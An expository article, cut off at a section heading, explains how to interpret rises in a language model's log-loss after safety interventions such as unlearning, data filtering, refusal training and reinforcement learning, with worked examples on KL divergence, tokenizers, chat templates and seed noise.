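# When a safety intervention raises a language model's log-loss, and what the rise means

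## Log-loss, perplexity and the interventions that raise them

Log-loss is the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Its log-loss is low when it gave high probabilities to what did come next. Developers train models to lower log-loss, but several safety interventions raise it, including removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and trying to make a finished model forget a subject. A rise of the same size might mean that the model has lost an ability, that the developer has trained it for something other than prediction, or even that it is now a better model.

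Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by log-loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which published its own figures alongside the proposal. Whether log-loss measures capability is a separate dispute, but anyone who treats it as a measure of capability needs to know how to interpret a rise caused by a safety intervention.

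### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. A small program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model receives it. For each position, the model then produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four, in which the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. To score a model on existing text, the program instead looks up the probability that the model gave to the actual token at each position.

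Log-loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61, and a probability of 0 makes the loss infinite. Researchers also call log-loss cross-entropy or, for a model that has only completed its first round of training, pretraining loss.

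Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given the words before it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| really | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| like | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 |

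The last column adds up to 8.00, and dividing that by the four tokens gives a log-loss of 2.00. "Really" accounts for two fifths of the total, because many other words could have followed "I".

The unit here is the nat, used with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits, so the sentence's log-loss is 2.89 bits per token. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability is the smallest number of bits that can encode the token for a receiver who holds the same model. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it into fewer bits. Greene compressed a megabyte of news articles from 2026. The compression program gzip used 3.03 bits per byte of text, while two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, used 0.80 and 0.60, not counting the considerable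 size of the models.

Perplexity is the exponential of log-loss. For the chocolate sentence it is $e^{2.00}$, or about 7.39, which one can read as the number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing among. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". They also report perplexities for three very simple models on *Wall Street Journal* text: 962 for one that used only how common each word is, 170 for one that also used the preceding word, and 109 for one that used the preceding two. The corresponding log-losses are 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69.

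Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss, so adding a fixed amount to the log-loss multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor. A log-loss increase of 0.03 nats raises perplexity by about 3%, regardless of the starting perplexity.

### The text and the model under test

Log-loss depends on both the model and the text it is measured on. The text must be held out, meaning kept out of training, because a model assigns misleadingly high probability to passages it has already trained on. It must also suit the purpose of the test. For example, Jurafsky and Martin would use chemistry lectures to test a model that will transcribe chemistry lectures. Research on safety interventions usually uses held-out text of the same kind as the pretraining data, as a stand-in for the training distribution. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that evaluations commonly report one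 perplexity for all of this text, though it comes from many domains with different language. Their benchmark measures perplexity on 546 domains.

The stage of training matters as much as the text. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure minimises only log-loss on that text. The resulting base model may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper, because the web contains both. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good responses, still minimising log-loss, but on the responses. In the last stage, preference alignment, the trainers supply pairs of responses, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, and training moves the model towards the accepted kind.

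A post-trained model is one that has been through either of the later stages. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge and post-training as what lets the model access it. OpenAI's published figures are for base models, the only ones trained entirely to lower log-loss. A post-trained model's log-loss on web text is still a real measurement, but it needs interpreting because the model has since been trained for something else.

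### Five interventions

Unlearning starts from a model that has already been trained. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Under their strict definition, unlearning succeeds if nobody can distinguish the resulting model from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. They object that much of the work called unlearning only lowers the probability of certain answers or scrambles the model's internal activity on a topic, and never makes the comparison with retraining. Safety researchers use the word more broadly, for any training meant to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge of a chosen subject. Such training can raise log-loss substantially. In tests on a Qwen3 model in *Compared to What?* (2026), by the time two common methods had reduced accuracy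 on the targeted facts to 15%, perplexity had risen by a factor of between 1.23 and 1.4, equivalent to a log-loss increase of 0.21 to 0.34 nats.

Data filtering acts before training. The developer runs a classifier over the corpus and drops documents on topics such as making pathogens more transmissible, so that the model never learns from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this data curation. The model then predicts such documents badly when tested on them. Filtering can also weaken abilities that the developer wanted to keep. Jurafsky and Martin note that models trained on data without toxic language are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity.

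Refusal training is part of post-training. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted response says that embezzling is a felony and the assistant can't help, while the rejected one starts by suggesting fake expense reports. Training on many such pairs shifts probability from answers to refusals. On web pages, though, a how-to question is more often followed by an answer than a refusal, so the shift raises log-loss on that text.

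Upweighting gives some training examples more influence than their natural frequency would. A developer might do this for a language with few speakers, or for documents in which an AI system behaves well. If such documents make up 1% of the corpus and each counts ten times, they supply about 9% of the training signal, and the model learns to assign them a far higher probability than their frequency in held-out text warrants.

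Calibration repair adjusts how confident a model is. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% are right. A common repair is to change the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. Values above 1 flatten the distribution. In the "So long and thanks for" example, an extreme temperature of 10 lowers the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.27. If "all" is the next word, the loss at that position rises from 0.82 to 1.31 nats, although the four candidates keep their order and the model has lost no knowledge. A temperature that corrects overconfidence on exam questions can also raise the loss on ordinary prose, though by less than in this example.

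### Three readings of a rise

A rise in log-loss worries developers most when it means lost capability, where the model can no longer do some task under any ordinary prompt and brief retraining does not restore the ability. The retraining condition is needed to rule out suppressed capability, a common and similar-looking case in which the model does not show an ability by default but still has most of what it needs for it. Log-loss alone does not distinguish the two, because a model that never learned a fact and a model trained to withhold it can both give the relevant token a probability of one in a thousand.

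A rise can also occur because the developer has trained the model towards an objective other than predicting the training distribution. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is, because it assigns that letter probability zero. Ivanov has in mind a laboratory that wants its perplexity to look high, perhaps to comply with a future limit. Refusal training also changes the objective, but less drastically, and its purpose is safety.

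A rise in log-loss can also mean that the model has improved. Jurafsky and Martin state in their textbook that the better model is the one that gives the test text a higher probability, and by that rule a rise is always bad. But the rule depends on their other advice, that the test text should resemble the language the model is for, and hardly anyone wants a model for the whole web, which includes spam and confident mistakes. On a page claiming that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that gives the truth a higher probability than the myth will have a higher log-loss than a model that does the reverse.

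The same rise in log-loss can have more than one correct interpretation. "Lost capability" and "changed objective" describe what happened to the model, whereas "better" judges its fitness for some use. Suppose a developer applies unlearning and refusal training to a public chatbot, which afterwards cannot lay out the steps for culturing a dangerous pathogen and declines when asked. The model has lost a capability and its objective has changed, and it may well be better as a public chatbot. It may also have lost some ordinary microbiology, in which case part of the rise reflects unintended damage.

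### Two interventions with the same average

A hypothetical model is tested on a held-out corpus in which 99% of the tokens are ordinary text and 1% are hazardous text, such as protocols for making nerve agents. Its log-loss is 2.00 nats per token on both kinds of text. Intervention A raises the loss on hazardous text to 5.00 and leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged. Intervention B raises the loss on both kinds by 0.03. Both interventions raise the average loss over the whole corpus to 2.03.

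| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss on ordinary text (99%) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| Log-loss on hazardous text (1%) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Log-loss on the whole corpus | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Perplexity on the whole corpus | 7.39 | 7.61 | 7.61 |

The average for A is $0.99 \times 2.00 + 0.01 \times 5.00 = 2.03$. A reader can't tell A from B using only the bottom two rows.

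After A, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token in hazardous text falls from 0.135 to 0.007, a factor of twenty. As far as prediction shows, A changed only how the model handles that material. We can't tell from the loss whether A erased the chemistry or taught the model to avoid it. After B, the probability of the correct token falls by 3% on every kind of text. The model still predicts a nerve-agent protocol almost as well as before, so B has achieved almost nothing as a safety measure. The loss also can't tell us whether B slightly damaged everything the model knows or made a small change of temperature that left its knowledge intact.

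A rise of 0.03 is not tiny by the standards of the field. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 OpenAI base models on held-out code from the company's own codebase. Log-loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A change of 0.03 is therefore some sixteen months of progress at the older pace and about ten weeks at the newer one. The conversion is rough, because the invented corpus is not OpenAI's code. It makes sense for B, since a model that is slightly worse at everything resembles a slightly older model, but not for A, since no earlier model in the ordinary line of development would match the current one on 99% of text and be twenty times worse on the rest.

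## Why a model that avoids some text must predict it worse

Log-loss is an average over text that people wrote, and some of that text is harmful. If training makes a model less likely to produce harmful text, the model gives those passages lower probabilities, and the average should go up. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) uses this argument to defend a method for making models less toxic. The paper describes higher perplexity as "somewhat inevitable" for strong methods, since their output disagrees with the test text. Text from its model had about twice the perplexity of text from a rival method, DExperts, yet human raters found it at least as fluent.

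The argument holds for a model that predicts its data perfectly, but it can fail for real models in several ways. Even where it holds, the unavoidable rise in log-loss is usually tiny.

### Entropy and excess loss

Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of a text $x$ in the training distribution, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The expected log-loss on a text drawn from $p$ splits into two parts:

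$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Dividing by the average number of tokens gives the loss per token. The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data. It is the loss of a predictor whose probabilities match the data's frequencies exactly, and it isn't zero, because people write unpredictable things. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is the excess loss, which a better model could remove. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this identity as a proposition and concludes that, because the entropy is fixed, minimising log-loss also minimises the divergence.

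The divergence is never negative. For any positive number $u$, $\ln u \le u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = q(x)/p(x)$ gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \le 1 - 1 = 0.$$

A model's excess log-loss, the amount above the minimum possible, is zero only if its distribution $q$ equals the data distribution $p$, meaning $q(x) = p(x)$ for every text $x$. The best possible predictor therefore assigns every harmful passage the same probability it has in the data distribution.

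Suppose that 70% of the replies on a forum are "yes" and 30% are "no". The entropy of the replies is 0.61 nats. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 correctly ranks "yes" as more likely, but its average loss is 0.76 nats. The excess of 0.15 nats comes from giving "no" too little probability.

Suppose that, for the model with a log-loss of 2.00, the entropy is 1.80 nats per token and the excess is 0.20. This split is invented, because nobody knows the entropy of web text. No intervention could then bring the loss below 1.80, but a bad enough one could raise it without limit.

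### The argument and its gaps

Set out by premises, the argument is:

1. Log-loss is lowest when the model matches the data.
2. The data contain harmful text.
3. The intervention makes that text less probable.
4. So log-loss rises.

The theorem just proved establishes the opening premise, but the conclusion that avoiding some text must raise the loss follows only for a model that starts at the minimum loss, and real models don't. Suppose a model gives harmful continuations a probability of 0.002, but they occur in the data at a rate of 0.001. Training that lowers the model's probability to 0.001 reduces the loss by 0.0003 nats per prediction. Lowering the probability further increases the loss again, but the loss stays below its original value until the probability falls to about 0.0004.

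*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) trained a multilingual model, Aya Expanse, to be less toxic, using data in different languages, and then measured its perplexity on neutral text. Perplexity on neutral English fell from 80.8 to 25.8 after training on German data, but rose to 141 after training on Spanish data. The high starting figure suggests that the model was far from optimal at predicting these sentences, so the fall probably had little to do with toxicity.

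The argument predicts a higher loss only if the test text contains harmful text, and corpora differ in how much they contain. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that a classifier marked 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus as toxic, against 0.6% in C4, a web corpus already filtered by keyword. If the test text contains nothing harmful, the argument predicts a small fall in loss. For example, cutting the probability of harmful text from 0.001 to 0.000001 and spreading the freed probability proportionally over all other text lowers the loss on harmless text by 0.001 nats per prediction.

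In practice the loss on harmless text often rises anyway. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) reports that detoxifying the model Mistral-7B raised its perplexity by 0.56 on a test set with no toxic sentences, and by more as the share of toxic sentences grew. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that PPLM, which steers a model away from toxic text as it writes, more than doubled perplexity on nontoxic tweets. Avoiding toxic text can't explain an increase on text that contains none, so these increases were side effects.

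The intervention may also make harmful text less probable only in some contexts. In one experiment in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), researchers trained GPT-2 further on documents marked at the start as toxic or nontoxic, then generated text with the nontoxic marker before every prompt. Such a model learns to predict toxic text after the toxic marker and avoid it after the nontoxic one. OpenAI's InstructGPT behaved similarly without markers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its output was less toxic than GPT-3's when it was instructed to be respectful, about as toxic without that instruction, and much more toxic when it was instructed to be toxic. Log-loss on web text is an average over the contexts found in web pages, few of which open with an instruction to be respectful. A model could therefore become much safer in conversation without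 changing that average.

### The smallest possible rise

Where the argument does hold, it also gives a number. Let $a$ be the probability of a harmful event in the data, and let $e$ be the probability that the model gives it after the intervention. The excess loss separates into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \left[a\ln\frac{a}{e} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-e}\right] + a\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{harm}}\,\|\,q_{\text{harm}}) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{rest}}\,\|\,q_{\text{rest}}).$$

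The bracket depends only on the total probability the model gives to harmful text. The other two parts measure the model's error in predicting which text appears within the harmful and harmless categories. Neither part can be negative. If the model matched the data beforehand, both are zero when the intervention scales the probability of all harmful text down by one factor and that of all other text up by another. The bracket is therefore the smallest excess loss any model can have while giving harmful text total probability $e$, and the smallest possible rise in loss for a model that matched the data beforehand.

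With $a = 0.001$ and $e = 0.000001$,

$$0.001\ln 1000 + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} = 0.00691 - 0.00100 \approx 0.0059 \text{ nats per decision}.$$

Each further tenfold cut adds $a\ln 10$, or 0.0023 nats. As $e$ approaches zero, $a\ln(a/e)$ grows without limit while the other term stays close to $-a$, so the total rise is unbounded but grows very slowly. To raise the loss by 0.03 nats this way alone, the model would have to cut the event's probability to about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. The formula also covers upweighting, where $e$ is larger than $a$.

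The rise in loss depends heavily on how often the choice between harmful and harmless text occurs. If it occurs at every token, the running example's loss goes from 2.00 to 2.0059 nats per token. If it occurs once per 1,000-token document, at the point where the text either turns harmful or doesn't, the same avoidance adds 0.0000059 nats per token.

Intervention A raised the loss on the hazardous 1% of a corpus from 2.00 to 5.00, far more than this minimum. If every document has 1,000 tokens, a model could make hazardous documents a thousand times rarer with a rise in average loss of only 0.059 nats per document, or 0.00006 per token. A raised the average loss over the whole corpus by 0.03 per token, about 500 times as much. It made the model worse at predicting every token of a nerve-agent protocol, even after several paragraphs have made the subject obvious. A model can avoid starting such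 protocols without predicting their later tokens any worse.

Welbl and colleagues prove a related bound for filters that reject toxic samples after a model has written them. If the filter accepts every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$, it cannot raise the loss on an $n$-token document by more than $-\frac{1}{n}\ln\varepsilon$ per token. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the maximum increase is 0.018 nats per token. The bound holds for any classifier, including one that flags every text mentioning a female actor. With that classifier, the filtered model would almost never produce such text, but its log-loss on it would barely change.

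### Reinforcement learning and the tilted distribution

Many developers make models safer by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a scoring system gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone is a bad objective, because the optimum is a model that writes only the highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If $b$ is that starting model, $r(x)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

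$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b).$$

The optimum is the starting distribution tilted by reward:

$$t(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,b(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a shorter proof. The definition of $t$ implies that $r(x)/\beta = \ln t(x) - \ln b(x) + \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $b$ and leaves

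$$J(q) = \beta\left[\ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,t)\right].$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $q = t$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose harmless text earns a reward of 1 and harmful text earns 0. Tilting then multiplies the odds of harmful text by $\exp(-1/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.145$ that factor is about one thousandth, so a probability of 0.001 falls to about $10^{-6}$. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor, so the same 0.001 falls to about $10^{-9}$. Tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group, so this idealised training causes exactly the minimum rise in log-loss.

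In real training, a reward learned from human preferences also scores tone, length and helpfulness, so it changes the probabilities of harmless text too. A neural network may also be unable to represent the tilted distribution. Dymetman argues that lowering $\beta$ then tends to push the model towards a handful of acceptable outputs at the expense of the others. That would raise log-loss far above the minimum.

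### The two directions of KL divergence

A penalty that keeps the new model close to the starting model does not limit the rise in log-loss, because KL divergence is not symmetric. If the starting model matches the data, the rise in log-loss is $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$, called forward KL. It averages over text from the starting model and is large when the new model gives too little probability to text that the starting model often writes. The penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b)$, called reverse KL. It averages over text from the new model and is large when the new model writes text that is improbable under the starting model. Text that the new model has stopped writing adds almost nothing to the penalty. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), this kind of training uses reverse KL because estimating it requires only samples from the model in training.

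For an event with an original probability of 0.001, the two quantities separate quickly:

| New probability of the event | Smallest rise in log-loss (forward KL) | Penalty for the same change (reverse KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.00019 | 0.00015 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.00067 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.00099 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.0197 | 0.0010 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0010 |

The penalty here never exceeds $-\ln(1-a)$, however completely the model avoids the event. Korbak and colleagues illustrate the case in the bottom row with a chatbot that must never curse. Its target distribution gives every text containing a curse zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged. Dymetman proves that, of all the distributions that never produce the banned text, this one is the closest to the starting model in reverse KL, and that tilted distributions approach it as $\beta$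 goes to zero. So the ban that changes the model least, by the measure used in training, makes log-loss infinite. In practice log-loss stays finite because ordinary language models give every token a nonzero probability.

If training is perfect and reaches the tilted distribution, the rise is at most the gap between the highest possible reward and the starting model's average reward, divided by $\beta$. In the example with $\beta = 0.145$, this limit is 0.0069 nats, a little above the true rise of 0.0059. Calculating the limit requires information about the reward as well as the size of the penalty.

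Reinforcement learning lowered the scores of OpenAI's InstructGPT on several public benchmarks, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* tested two remedies. Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ reduced reward a good deal and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP. Adding a term that rewarded the model for predicting pretraining text restored both with little loss of reward. That term is log-loss with its sign reversed, so it works in the forward direction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the added term also brought in web text, whereas the penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts.

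Supervised training always minimises forward KL, but this penalises low probability only on text in the training set. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that divides its probability between old and new kinds of text. When a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples are old, the optimal model gives old text a total probability of $\lambda$. The loss on old text therefore rises by $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats per document, when a tenth of the examples are old, and rises without limit when none are.

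For moderate changes, forward and reverse KL are about equally informative. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to classify images of digits and clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and tried to predict the accuracy it lost on clothing from the shift in its digit predictions. Forward KL explained 96% of the variation in lost accuracy, and reverse KL explained 93%. The two are also close in the top row of the table. They differ substantially when a model pushes the probability of some output towards zero, as safety training often aims to do.

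### Where the rise falls

We can infer more about a safety intervention from how far a rise in log-loss exceeds the necessary minimum, and from which text it occurs on, than from whether log-loss rises or falls, which is weak evidence by itself.

Welbl and colleagues measured both in an experiment on data filtering. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 from which they had removed every document above a chosen toxicity score, and then tested the models on documents of different toxicity:

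| Training data | Loss on least toxic documents (score below 0.1) | Loss on most toxic documents (score 0.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Scores up to 0.2 (85% of documents) | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Scores up to 0.05 (22% of documents) | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The milder filter raised the loss by 0.54 nats on the most toxic documents and by 0.03 on the least toxic, a ratio of 18 to 1, which is roughly what a developer would hope for. With the strict filter, the ratio fell to about 5 to 1, and most of the increase in average loss came from harmless text. Toxic documents are 0.6% of C4, so their rise of 0.90 adds only about 0.005 nats to the average. Documents with toxicity scores below 0.1 are 57% of the corpus, so their rise of 0.17 adds about 0.10.

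A model that only made toxic documents a thousand times rarer would have the minimum extra loss, about 0.035 nats per document, or less than 0.0001 per token for a document of 500 tokens. Almost none of the strict filter's rise was therefore necessary for avoiding toxic text. Much of it probably came from discarding 78% of the training documents, including many with scores between 0.05 and 0.1 that few people would call toxic. In this case the excess did reflect lost capability. The resulting model had about the same overall loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

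A rise on harmless text can also be concentrated in a small part of it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* found that PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on nontoxic tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on nontoxic text that mentioned minority identities. Under the strongest detoxification, perplexity was more than 400 times as high on nontoxic tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. A ratio of 400 is a gap of 6.0 nats per token, but only about 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English, so a rise of that size there would add only 0.004 nats to the corpus average.

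## When the measured rise misleads: faulty comparisons and averages

The average log-loss over a corpus can hide severe damage to a model's predictions of one group's language, as the figures for African-American English show. The average can also rise when an intervention has done no damage. Researchers sometimes compare log-losses that were measured with different tokenizers or input formats, or that differ only by chance, and attribute the difference to the intervention. They have to correct these errors before asking which groups the intervention harms.

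### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Log-loss per token depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits a text into. If a model's total loss on a document is 4,000 nats and its tokenizer splits the document into 2,000 tokens, its log-loss is 2.00 nats per token. A second model assigns the document the same probability, but its tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and produces only 1,800 tokens, so its log-loss is 4,000 / 1,800 = 2.22 nats per token. The second model looks worse by 0.22 nats per token, although both predict the document equally well. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias of per-token perplexity against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

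The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text, because their number is the same for every model. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \frac{\text{log-loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2}.$$

Both models in the example come to 0.64 bits per byte.

Most interventions on a finished model don't change its tokenizer, so per-token figures are fine for a before-and-after comparison on one text. They can mislead when a developer filters a corpus and trains a new tokenizer on what remains, or when someone compares a safer model with another laboratory's or compares different kinds of text. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that documents ranged from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token. A rise of 0.10 nats per token is 0.060 bits per byte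 at the low end of that range and 0.026 at the high end.

Bits per byte also has limits. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, examined untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The log-loss per token of such a model is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, so the smallest vocabulary scores best. Under bits per byte, the vocabulary that scores best has about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 117,000 on Russian and 504 on Hindi. A tokenizer has already learned from data which strings are common, so even a random choice among its tokens favours ordinary text. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that if two tokenizers' untrained models make different predictions, no metric can meet all three of these conditions: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models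 get the same score. Bits per byte meets the first two but not the third.

They also looked at one network that other researchers had trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. Bits per byte on a benchmark's text correlated only weakly with the models' scores on that benchmark. The strongest of four correlations, on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, was −0.30, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. So if a safety intervention comes with a new tokenizer, a small difference in bits per byte may have nothing to do with the intervention. Keeping the old tokenizer is the simplest way to avoid this problem.

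### Chat models without their format

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Researchers who measure such a model's log-loss on web pages often leave out the template, so the model has to predict text in a format that its chat training did not prepare it for.

*Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) reports a perplexity on Wikipedia articles of 12.66 for Meta's base model Llama-2-7b and 17.04 for the chat version, a gap of 0.30 nats. The researchers then trained both models further for an unrelated purpose. The base model's perplexity barely changed, but the chat model's fell to between 15.4 and 15.9, closing roughly a quarter to a third of the gap. This training is unlikely to have taught the chat model much about Wikipedia. The paper suggests that it undid some of the instruction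 tuning. If so, the part of the gap that closed was not due to lost knowledge.

A model's average loss can also rise while its predictions improve on many kinds of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than the base model's. It then identified 26 kinds of text on which the two models differed. The chat model predicted 17 of them better, including web markup and several features of narrative style, while the base model was better at source attributions and archival formatting. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), the perplexities of six base models agreed well with a separate ranking of their knowledge of economics, but the perplexities of their chat versions were not a reliable indicator of that knowledge.

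Adding the template for both models doesn't solve the problem. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends leaving the template out for both. Its method recognises related models from their outputs, and its accuracy improved by 1 to 3% on raw prompts. Raw prompts therefore make sense for tracing a model's ancestry, but they still can't separate lost knowledge from an unfamiliar format. A researcher could partly separate the two by scoring the chat model twice on the same document, once as raw text and once as the assistant's reply to a request to continue the text, counting only the document's own tokens. If the loss is much lower the second time, the format explains much of the apparent rise.

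### Seeds and small test sets

Two training runs with the same data and settings end with slightly different losses if their seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines the network's random starting values and the random order in which it reads the documents. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats across five runs of a model with 50 million parameters, and up to three times as much variation between seeds under less favourable training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation was 0.0082 for a model with 300 million parameters and little training data. *SPICE* (2026) cites values of up to 0.011 for models with 134 million parameters.

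If a developer trains one model on filtered data and one on the full corpus, the gap between them carries noise from both runs. Its standard deviation is then $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run:

| Model size | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard deviation of the gap between two runs | A rise of 0.03, in standard deviations of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 0.0027 | 0.0038 | 7.9 |
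| 300 million parameters | 0.0082 | 0.0116 | 2.6 |
| 134 million parameters | 0.011 | 0.0156 | 1.9 |

A rise of 0.03 is unmistakable in the top row but could be chance in the bottom row. Larger models may vary less between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on eight seeds and found that their perplexity on Wikipedia text was relatively stable, while their accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly. But repeated runs take a lot of compute, and many pretraining studies, including *SPICE*, use a single seed. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes an estimate that takes less compute, the spread of scores among the last few saved copies of the model from one run.

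*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that it had been comparing interventions "against zero", as if repeating a run would return the same score. When the seed was varied, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually quote. Interventions on a finished model avoid part of this noise, because the models before and after share the same pretraining run. The intervention's training still involves some randomness, so it is worth repeating, and repeating it takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

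The choice of test text also adds noise. The OpenEuroLLM researchers used 204,800 sequences, so the choice of text contributed only 0.00063 nats to their standard deviation. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of sequences, so with 500 it would have been about 0.013 nats, nearly half of a 0.03-nat rise. Testing both models on the same text removes much of this error, because a difficult passage raises both losses.

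Testing the models on the same text doesn't help if the sample contains none of the relevant material. If 1% of documents are hazardous, a random test set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Intervention A, which raised the loss only on hazardous text, would then appear to have had no effect.

### Memorised passages and extreme tokens

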